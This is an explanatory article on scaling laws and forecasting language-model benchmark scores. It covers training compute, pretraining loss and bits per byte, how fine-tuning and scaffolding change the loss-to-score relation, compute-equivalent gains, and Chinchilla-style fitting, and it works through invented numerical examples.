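# From training compute to loss to benchmark scores: how pretraining and fine-tuning improvements change the relation

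## The chain from compute to loss to benchmark score

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing and code. Bigger models trained on more text predict better, and the improvement has followed curves regular enough to extrapolate. Forecasters use those curves to estimate a model's abilities before it is built, usually in two steps. They first estimate how well the model will predict text, based on the amount of computation its developer plans to use. They then use that estimate to predict the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as exam questions, mathematics problems or programming jobs.

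The procedure suits a model that is more or less finished once it has learned to predict text, but few models now are. Developers train the text predictor further, connect it to software tools and let it reason at length before it answers. They also keep changing the text-prediction stage itself. Whether a two-step forecast remains accurate after these changes depends on which step each change affects.

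### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb needs only two quantities, the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D that the model processes during training. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and the program that cuts text into them is a tokenizer. The rule is

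C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting operations. To process one token, a model with N parameters multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

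In this count, Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the part of the compute that grows with the length of the text in front of the model. They considered that part small as long as the model's width (the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token) exceeds a twelfth of the context length. Nearly any model meets this condition at their context length of 1,024 tokens, but a context of 100,000 tokens requires a width above about 8,300. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) restates the rule for a single pass through the text, in which case D is both the size of the dataset and the number of tokens processed. If developers repeat their data, D has to be the number of tokens processed to give the right compute. The rule covers pretraining, the text-prediction stage, which is what "training compute" normally refers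 to in these forecasts, even though later stages of training now use compute of their own.

### Pretraining loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", gives "like" 0.5 after "I really", and gives "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss. Over a long text the formula is the same:

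L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens predicted. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, here 10, and it has a handy reading: the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Since the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, "cross-entropy loss" and "log-perplexity" are two names for one quantity.

When the loss is computed with base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit, and it also measures how well the model compresses text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability is the minimum number of bits needed to store that token so that anyone with the same model can recover it. A model that predicts better therefore also compresses better. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, describes pretraining as training a compressor, and most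 other methods as ways of using what the compressor has learned (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

A loss figure is meaningful only for a given tokenizer and text. If another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into two tokens and a model gives the pair a combined probability of 0.02, as before, the prediction is no better. But the same total loss is now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the loss per token drops from 2.30 to 1.73 and the perplexity from 10 to 5.6. Kaplan and colleagues noted that several constants in their fitted formulas depend on vocabulary and tokenization and so have no fundamental meaning.

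The standard remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which no tokenizer can change. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

The three predicted words and their spaces take up 22 bytes, and both tokenizers yield 0.45 bits per byte. The measure still depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) follows the usual view and lists it as tokenization-agnostic. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested bits per byte on untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. These models have learned nothing and should score the same, but their scores differ because a larger vocabulary raises the bits per token and lowers the tokens per byte, and the two effects don't cancel. On English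 web text, the untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte. A gap that large may not carry over to trained models, but small differences in bits per byte across tokenizers warrant some caution.

Bits per byte does not correct for the choice of text, and some text is easier to predict. This matters less within one family of models, since Kaplan and colleagues found that losses on other kinds of text ran roughly parallel to the loss on the training distribution, with a near-constant offset. It matters a great deal between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed held-out sample of its codebase, so its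 figure of about 0.91 for GPT-4 holds only for that code. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, therefore says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared but their values cannot. Even one company's series can contain a break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

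### From base model to working system

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training includes all later changes to the model's parameters. Fine-tuning on examples trains the model on worked answers of the kind developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checking program or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant among the things this stage teaches.

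Scaffolding and extra computation at run time also raise scores, without changing the model's parameters. Scaffolding, or a harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan. The extra computation is mostly a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. In Raschka's rough division, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

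Pretraining loss is a property of the base model alone. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower it either. A developer can therefore make several products from one base model, with the same loss but quite different benchmark scores. Scores also depend on the test conditions. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, examined four measures of progress and found no acceleration on one of them, which was based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests, as a possible explanation, that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. It also observes that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and larger run-time budgets all arrived within the same few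 months, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them from released models alone.

### Two functions in a row

Write C for training compute, L for pretraining loss and S for the benchmark score. The forecast is then a chain of two functions:

L = f(C) and S = g(L), so S = g(f(C))

The compute-to-loss curve f slopes downward. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) gives its usual form as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each f belongs to one recipe, meaning everything developers settle before a run except its size: data, architecture, tokenizer, optimizer and schedule. The loss-to-score curve g rises as loss falls, and people often draw it as an S-shape that is flat near chance, steep in the middle and flat again near a perfect score. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve to convert pretraining loss into proficiency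 at individual skills. It states that this is a working assumption, and it models run-time computation separately.

With the two functions apart, one can say where an improvement ought to act.

| What changes | Effect on f | Effect on g |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, optimizer | Less compute for a given loss | Little, in principle |
| Pretraining data | Usually shifts | Often shifts too |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | None | Higher score at a given loss |
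| Scaffolding, run-time reasoning | None | Higher score at a given loss |

A change in training data may alter a benchmark score without altering the loss, because loss is an average over all sorts of tokens and a benchmark draws on only some of what the model must know to predict them. Adding mathematics to the training mixture, for example, may raise the mathematics score and leave the average loss unchanged. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared models trained on two data distributions and found that they scored differently at the same compute, for instance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Because the comparison fixes compute rather than loss, it cannot separate a shift in f from a shift in g. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), on an experimental language model, comes closer to doing so. Scores rose as loss fell in the first stage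 of training, but in the second, lower final losses went with worse scores, which the report attributes to a mismatch between the new training data and the benchmarks. However, these are training losses, so a change of mixture alters the text on which loss is measured as well as the model.

### Why forecasters want the chain

Some forecasters skip the loss and fit benchmark scores directly to compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a two-parameter law that does this within a single recipe, provided the models already beat chance on the task. This condition is a problem for hard benchmarks, because small models score near chance on them and their scores don't show when larger models will start to improve. Loss falls steadily through the same range, and a developer can measure it on models trained with a tiny fraction of the target model's compute.

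Accuracy also changes more abruptly than loss because each question is marked either right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.40 and the wrong answers 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. It gets the point because the right answer is the most probable. If the wrong answers instead have probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, the model gets no point, though the right answer is as probable as before. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and pretraining loss does not depend on them.

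For this reason, many forecasters add an intermediate step to g. They first predict the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the benchmark's correct answers, and then convert it into accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites work that fits both stages on a model ladder, a series of small models built to one recipe, using roughly 1% of the target model's compute. Forecasters can then use the small models' losses to estimate the large model's benchmark score before training it.

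### The single-mapping assumption

A ladder built with one recipe needs a g for that recipe only. Forecasts across companies or years require the same g to hold for models built in different ways. Strictly, this means that any two models with the same loss on the same text, in comparable units, should have the same expected score, whatever their data, post-training or scaffolding. In practice, a forecaster can accept differences in expected score between such models if they are small compared with the change being forecast.

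*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained base models of several sizes, using several strategies for getting more out of limited data, and plotted their benchmark results against bits per byte on held-out text. All the runs fell on one curve, which suggests that the relation between loss and benchmark score in base models doesn't depend on model size or data strategy.

Other changes to pretraining fit the assumption less well. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents in the same order but with different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and the score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, where a strong negative value would have meant that better prediction brings better results. The scores varied little more than they would across repeated runs of one model, which partly explains the weak correlations,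 although the least noisy benchmark also had the weakest one. Schaeffer and Koyejo also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on noise. The bits needed to encode a correct answer cover using the expected form, choosing the right option and spelling it out, but multiple-choice accuracy measures only the choice.

Post-training is a much bigger problem for the assumption that one g holds for all models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed base-model perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, rose by about 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. This matters beyond forecasting because Pachocki has proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based partly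 on perplexity. If one g held for all models, capping how well base models predict text would also cap their scores, but Ivanov's estimate implies that about half the yearly gain would continue under such a cap.

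## What the arithmetic implies when one link changes

A small invented example shows how differently the two functions respond to better methods. None of its numbers comes from a real model. Suppose that one recipe has the compute-to-loss curve

L = 1.8 + 0.6 × (C ÷ 10²²)^(−0.1)

and that its models' scores on a four-choice test follow

S = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + exp(20 × (L − 2.2)))

In the first formula, 1.8 is the loss floor, which no amount of compute can lower because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, L − 1.8, is the reducible loss, and halving it takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much compute. In the second formula, 0.25 is the score from guessing, 20 sets the steepness of the curve, and 2.2 is the midpoint, the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

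At 10²³ FLOP, the reducible loss is 0.6 × 10^(−0.1) = 0.477, so the loss is 2.277, which is 0.077 above the midpoint. Multiplying that difference by 20 gives 1.53, and exp(1.53) is 4.63, so the score is 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + 4.63), or 38%.

### A better optimizer

Now suppose that a new optimizer reaches every loss with a third of the compute. C becomes 3C in the first formula, the loss at 10²³ FLOP drops to 2.227, and the score rises to 53%. The pretraining efficiency gain is the ratio of the compute that the two recipes need for the same loss:

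pretraining efficiency gain = C_old(L) ÷ C_new(L)

Researchers can measure a gain in compute efficiency without running a benchmark, by comparing how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss. For instance, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, a 2026 paper on model architecture, estimates these amounts by interpolating within model ladders. It reports a gain of about 1.34x for one design near 10²⁰ FLOP.

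The optimizer has the same effect as tripling compute on every task whose score depends only on the loss, whatever the shape of g, because it changes the loss that g converts to a score. The gain is 3x at every scale because the example assumes that the whole curve moves sideways by the same distance on a logarithmic compute axis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) contrasts such a shift with a change of slope, which makes the gain depend on scale, and the gains from some real pretraining improvements do grow with compute. Even when the compute gain is a constant 3x, the gain in points varies with scale. In the example, it is 3 points at 10²² FLOP, 14 at 10²³ and 12 at 10²⁴.

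### A better fine-tuning method

With the old optimizer, if a new fine-tuning method moves the midpoint from 2.2 to 2.3, the loss at 10²³ FLOP is still 2.277. That loss is now below the midpoint, and the score is 71%.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses such improvements in units of compute. One measures the score of a model trained with compute C, first without the method and then with it. One then estimates the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to match the higher score. The gain is C′ ÷ C. Both models should make the best use of their compute, or the comparison partly measures poor training.

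In the example, a tuned model with loss L scores the same as an untuned one with loss L − 0.1. To reach 71%, the untuned model therefore has to cut its reducible loss from 0.4766 to 0.3766. Since reducible loss falls with the 0.1 power of compute, the required increase is the ratio of the two raised to the power 10: (0.4766 ÷ 0.3766)¹⁰ = 10.5. For a midpoint shift of d, the formula is

compute-equivalent gain = ((L − 1.8) ÷ (L − 1.8 − d))¹⁰

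| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score before | Score after | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.400 | 26% | 34% | 6.2x |
| 10²³ | 2.277 | 38% | 71% | 10.5x |
| 10²⁴ | 2.179 | 70% | 94% | 21.5x |
| 10²⁶ | 2.039 | 97% | 99.6% | 227x |

The method moves the midpoint by 0.1 in every row. The compute-equivalent gain rises only because 0.1 is a growing share of the remaining reducible loss. A compute-equivalent gain that increases with scale is therefore weak evidence that a method helps larger models more. In the example, the benefit in benchmark points peaks in the middle of the curve and has almost vanished at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the compute-equivalent gain is largest.

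The figure also depends on the task. If the fine-tuning method moves the midpoint by only 0.02 on a second test with the same original curve, the gain at 10²³ FLOP is (0.4766 ÷ 0.4566)¹⁰, or about 1.5x, and the score rises from 38% to 43%. Davidson and colleagues also found large differences between tasks in practice.

A compute gain can be measured as how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one, or as how much less the new one needs to match the old. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) also raises this choice. For the optimizer, both answers are 3x. For the fine-tuning method at 10²³ FLOP, the first is 10.5x and the second is 6.7x, because the tuned model needs only 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to reach 38%, the old method's score at 10²³ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by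 defining the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with C ÷ f(C) matches the old one with C. A single multiplier is then the value of f(C) at one stated C. This definition works for any measure of performance, including loss, so it also covers pretraining efficiency gains.

### Where the gain becomes infinite

The formula's denominator reaches zero when the reducible loss equals the midpoint shift. With a shift of 0.1, this happens at a loss of 1.9, or about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. From there on, an untuned model would need a loss at or below the floor to match the tuned model, which no finite amount of compute can achieve. The gain is then infinite, even though the untuned model's ceiling on this test is 99.97% and fine-tuning can raise that by only about 0.02 points, too little to notice.

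A very high gain can also stand for a large difference in scores. Gundlach and colleagues note that the required compute is undefined whenever the older method's performance levels off below the target. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, describes the extreme case of a test on which larger models do worse, so adding compute moves the score away from the target. Davidson and colleagues decline to give figures for many kinds of scaffolding because a bare model cannot browse the web or run code at all, so comparing it with a model that can gives no meaningful figure in FLOP. A very high gain may therefore reflect a powerful method, a task on which extra pretraining hardly helps, or both. Reporting the two scores next to the gain makes it easier to tell which explanation applies.

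### One number for effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to put better methods and bigger training runs on one scale. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) already combined hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency in this way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

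With the new optimizer, a run of 10²³ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Putting that number into the old formulas gives the right loss and the right score on both tests. As Epoch AI points out, the definition of effective compute relies on the old and new curves being parallel.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, built the idea into the loss formula itself. They multiplied the number of parameters N and the amount of data D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year:

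N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is the reference year and a and b are the rates of progress. Since compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows through better methods at the rate a + b. They explicitly left out improvements after pretraining, which keeps the quantity within f, where it makes sense.

The fine-tuned model's effective compute depends on how it is measured. It is 10²³ FLOP by loss, 1.05 × 10²⁴ by the first test and 1.5 × 10²³ by the second. In this example, reusing the first test's 10.5x multiplier causes a larger error across tasks than across scales. Using it on the second test gives a prediction of 71%, but the model scores 43%. The error is smaller if the multiplier is kept on the first test and carried from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, where the prediction is 91% and the true score is 94%.

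The ambiguity also appears in company policies. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Larsen quotes a definition in which Anthropic counted improvements to both pretraining and fine-tuning, but gave loss on a test set as its example of how to track them, which would miss the fine-tuning improvements entirely. Larsen also objects that companies rarely state the baseline methods, the scale or the benchmark, and suggests that they use scores on a cheap benchmark to decide when to run fuller evaluations. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute reduces progress to one dimension but treats it as a useful abstraction. The abstraction is reasonable for pretraining gains that are roughly constant, but much less so once post-training supplies a large part of the improvement.

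Adding up raw FLOP from all stages of training does not solve the problem either. In the example, using 1% more compute for pretraining at 10²³ FLOP raises the score by about 0.1 points, while the fine-tuning method raises it by 33 points if it uses the same amount of extra compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly argues that a small amount of reasoning training took OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, well past GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests, whereas the same compute used for further pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

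### When gains multiply

Two pretraining gains of 3x and 2x combine to 6x if each is constant across scales and neither weakens the other. Gains often do weaken each other. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an older type of network and measured a combined gain of 7.9x, while the gains from the individual changes multiply to 21.7x.

A pretraining gain and a fine-tuning gain interact even if the two methods don't interfere. At 10²³ FLOP, the optimizer alone gives a 3x gain and the fine-tuning method alone gives 10.5x, but together they give 43x, which is more than the product of about 32x. This is because the new optimizer makes the model as good as an old one trained on 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and at that scale the fine-tuning method gives 14.4x. Multiplying the two gains gives the right total only if one measures the second with the first already in place.

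If two fine-tuning methods each move the midpoint by 0.1, their combined gain depends on what they fix. If their shifts add up, the combined gain is 231x, about twice the 111x from multiplying their separate gains. If both fix the same weakness and the midpoint still moves by only 0.1, the gain stays at 10.5x. Davidson and colleagues suspected that real combinations fall well below the product, but had too little data to test this. Lifland and colleagues accounted for overlap by ranking categories of methods and raising each successive category's gain to a smaller power, set by a constant of 0.6. Two gains of 10x would then combine to 10 × 10^0.6, or about 40x. They call the constant arbitrary, and their estimated growth in total gains ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 powers of ten a year depending on its value.

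### Forecasting from an old curve

A forecaster who fitted g to the untuned models would predict 70% at 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with the new fine-tuning scores 94%, so the forecast is 24 points too low even though its loss prediction is exactly right. The error is largest where the old curve is steep, and it is small near either end, so a few accurate forecasts on nearly solved tests are weak evidence about whether g has changed.

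Adding newer models to the fit can cause the opposite error. Suppose the data consist of an untuned model at 10²² FLOP that scores 26% and a tuned one at 10²³ that scores 71%. A curve of the same form through both points has a steepness of 36 instead of 20, because it includes the gain from fine-tuning in the effect of lower loss. It predicts 99% at 10²⁴ FLOP, but a model with the same fine-tuning will score only 94%. Such a fit can work while compute and post-training keep advancing at their past rates, but it cannot predict scores if one of them slows down.

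### Why equal loss need not mean equal ability

So far, g has changed because of something done after pretraining. Two base models with the same loss could also differ in ability, partly because loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few of them may matter. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token worked solution decide whether the answer is right, and a model's probability for each of the ten rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 35%. The loss on the solution falls by only 10 × ln(0.9/0.5) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.006. Another model could achieve the same reduction by raising its probability for every token by about 0.6% of its previous value, and it would still almost never get all ten right.

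This is a particular problem with long texts. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models can keep a low perplexity on a long document even when they can't access the information they need. It also cites earlier work by Fang and colleagues, who attributed the problem to the averaging and proposed computing perplexity on far fewer tokens.

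Veličković and colleagues then prove a result about averaging for a simple task, in which a model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to copy the string. The proof assumes a decoder-only Transformer, the type used for most language models, with "compact" position embeddings, a technical condition that most common ways of encoding word order meet. It also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable symbol and that its probabilities never fall below some tiny positive number. Finally, it assumes that the model correctly copies every prefix of some infinitely long string, with a probability of at least 1 − γ for each symbol, where γ is below one half.

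Under these assumptions, for any margin ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length N, there is a string of length N that the model copies wrongly although its log-perplexity on that string is below

−ln(1 − γ) + ε

If the model copies the infinite string with complete certainty, γ is zero, and the log-perplexity on the wrongly copied strings tends to zero as they get longer.

The proof takes a long string that the model copies correctly and flips one symbol. Pasten and colleagues had already proved that such a Transformer gives nearly identical outputs for two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. One flip in a long string is small enough, so the model still writes the original string and gets the flipped symbol wrong. That mistake adds one large term to the sum of negative log-probabilities, but dividing by N makes it negligible.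 If the model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.001, the term is 6.9, which adds only 0.0007 to the average over 10,000 symbols.

Veličković and colleagues tested for the effect in a small Transformer trained to copy and in Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. They compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the log-perplexities converged while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes stopped early.

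The theorem proves that failing inputs exist but doesn't show that they are common. It concerns one model on specially chosen strings, whereas a compute-to-loss curve describes average loss over a large sample of ordinary text. Its log-perplexity also conditions each prediction on the model's own earlier output, while pretraining loss conditions on the true text. If the model samples its output at random, the argument holds only if the expected number of copying errors stays well below one, and it supports no firm conclusion for strings too short for the two sets of outputs to have converged. The theorem therefore shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee correctness, but it doesn't show how much benchmark scores can differ between two models with equal pretraining loss.

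Confidence creates a separate difficulty, which would remain even with a single token. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the probability 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is

−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

Suppose a model answers two-choice questions correctly 80% of the time and gives each answer it chooses a probability of 0.6. Its log-perplexity is 0.59. If that probability rises to 0.8, the log-perplexity falls to 0.50 with no change in accuracy. Even if accuracy then dropped to 75%, the log-perplexity would be 0.57, still lower than at the start. A model that is right 85% of the time but gives every chosen answer a probability of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of 0.70, the worst of the four, because each confident mistake raises the average so much. Real models are not equally confident about every answer,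 so the formula illustrates the effect but cannot give its size for a real benchmark.

Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, and tested versions saved throughout training. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 symbols, the correlation between log-perplexity and a measure of accuracy was −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 symbols, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. Forecasters usually measure pretraining loss on text that resembles the training data, as in the first test, but a benchmark of unfamiliar or much longer problems may be more like the second.

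## Fitting loss to compute in controlled training runs

Developers estimate the compute-to-loss curve f by experiment. They train a model ladder, record the losses and fit a formula to them. The simplest formula depends on compute alone:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss floor, A sets the size of the reducible loss, and α sets how fast that loss shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.15, ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss.

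The same compute can pay for a large model trained on few tokens or a small model trained on many, and the two will usually end with different losses. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind therefore separated the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D in a 2022 paper, which people usually call "Chinchilla" after the model it introduced:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B scale the terms. A and α have different values here than in the formula for compute alone.

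*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the 2026 study of limited data whose models fell on one loss-to-score curve, gives a full set of constants: E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* obtained them from models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on up to 30 billion tokens of fresh text from an open corpus called Dolma-3. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, N^0.283 is about 305 and D^0.435 about 24,200, so the predicted loss is

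1.35 + 205/305 + 16,597/24,200 = 1.35 + 0.67 + 0.68 = 2.71

after rounding. The typical error of the fit was about 4% of the loss, or 0.12 in this case. Doubling the model's size would also lower the predicted loss by 0.12, so a single prediction from this fit is fairly rough.

### The equal-compute method

To find the best balance between parameters and data, most large AI developers use a method called IsoFLOP, for "equal FLOP". Researchers choose a compute budget C and use all of it to train each of several models of different sizes, so a model with N parameters gets D = C/(6N) tokens. They plot loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola to the points and take its lowest point as the best size. After repeating this at several budgets, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of compute. The slope of this line is the exponent at which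 model size should grow with compute. The lowest loss at each budget, plotted against compute, gives the curve f.

This table uses the constants above to illustrate one such experiment. Each row uses 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the losses are calculated, not measured. The two smallest models would need more fresh text than the study used, and the largest model exceeds the study's size range.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
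|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million | 96 billion | 1.21 | 0.28 | 2.84 |
| 150 million | 48 billion | 1.00 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 300 million | 24 billion | 0.82 | 0.51 | 2.67 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.67 | 0.68 | 2.71 |
| 1.2 billion | 6 billion | 0.55 | 0.93 | 2.83 |

The exact minimum is at 321 million parameters. Halving or doubling the model size from there adds less than 0.05 to the loss, so a little noise in the measurements can move the apparent minimum a long way.

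Algebra gives the same minimum without a plot. If C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the two-variable formula makes both reducible parts shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which recovers the one-variable formula. With these constants, the exponent on compute is 0.17.

This also shows that loss depends on compute alone only if developers follow a fixed rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. The 75-million-parameter model in the table reaches a loss that a well-balanced run would reach with half the compute. Developers often choose such an unbalanced run because a small model is cheaper to use. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that small and medium production models are usually meant to be overtrained in this way, while the largest models still tend to be near the optimum.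 To predict the loss of an overtrained model, a forecaster needs the parameter count N and the token count D separately.

Fitting a parabola introduces an error, because the true curve is not quite a parabola unless α and β are equal. In the example, a parabola through the three middle rows has its minimum at 318 million parameters, while one fitted to all five rows has its minimum at 309 million. Czech and colleagues show that the error grows with the range of sizes and with the difference between the exponents. If every experiment covers the same range around its true optimum, the estimated size is wrong by the same factor at every budget and the slope is unaffected. But if the ranges shift away from the optimum as budgets rise, the slope is wrong too, and extrapolation magnifies the error.

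Czech and colleagues compared the parabola method with fitting the whole two-variable formula directly, using data from Meta's Llama 3, a family of open models. For a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the parabola method's estimate of the optimal number of training tokens was about 60% higher. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. The effect on a loss forecast is small, because with an exponent near 0.15, losing 6.5% of the compute raises the reducible loss by about 1%. The two methods nearly agreed once Czech and colleagues removed off-centre experiments and those with too little curvature to locate a minimum.

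### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the re-fit

Power laws for loss predate large language models. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues found them in translation, image classification, language modelling and speech recognition. According to 机器之心's *刚刚，翁荔博客上新* (2026), a Chinese translation of part of Weng's review of scaling laws, better models shifted the error curves in that work but did not seem to change their slopes.

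Kaplan and colleagues applied the idea to large language models in 2020. They found that their models' loss fell as a power of parameters, training tokens or compute when the other two were not the bottleneck. The blog post *Scaling laws* lists the exponents as 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most additional compute on larger models, using about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens for every tenfold increase in compute.

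Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, describes the three methods behind this result: training models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data, running IsoFLOP experiments, and fitting the two-variable formula directly. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It performed better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

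The two recommendations diverge quickly as compute grows. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 166 times as large, trained on 6 times as many tokens, while Chinchilla's rule increases both model size and tokens about 32 times.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters out of their counts. These parameters make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. A standard Transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so eight layers of width 512 have about 25 million. The embedding table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens adds another 26 million. In a model with 96 layers of width 12,288, the same vocabulary's table adds less than 0.4%. Leaving out the table makes small models look much smaller than they are and so exaggerates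 how fast the best model size grows with compute. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's way of counting and at Kaplan's small scale, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

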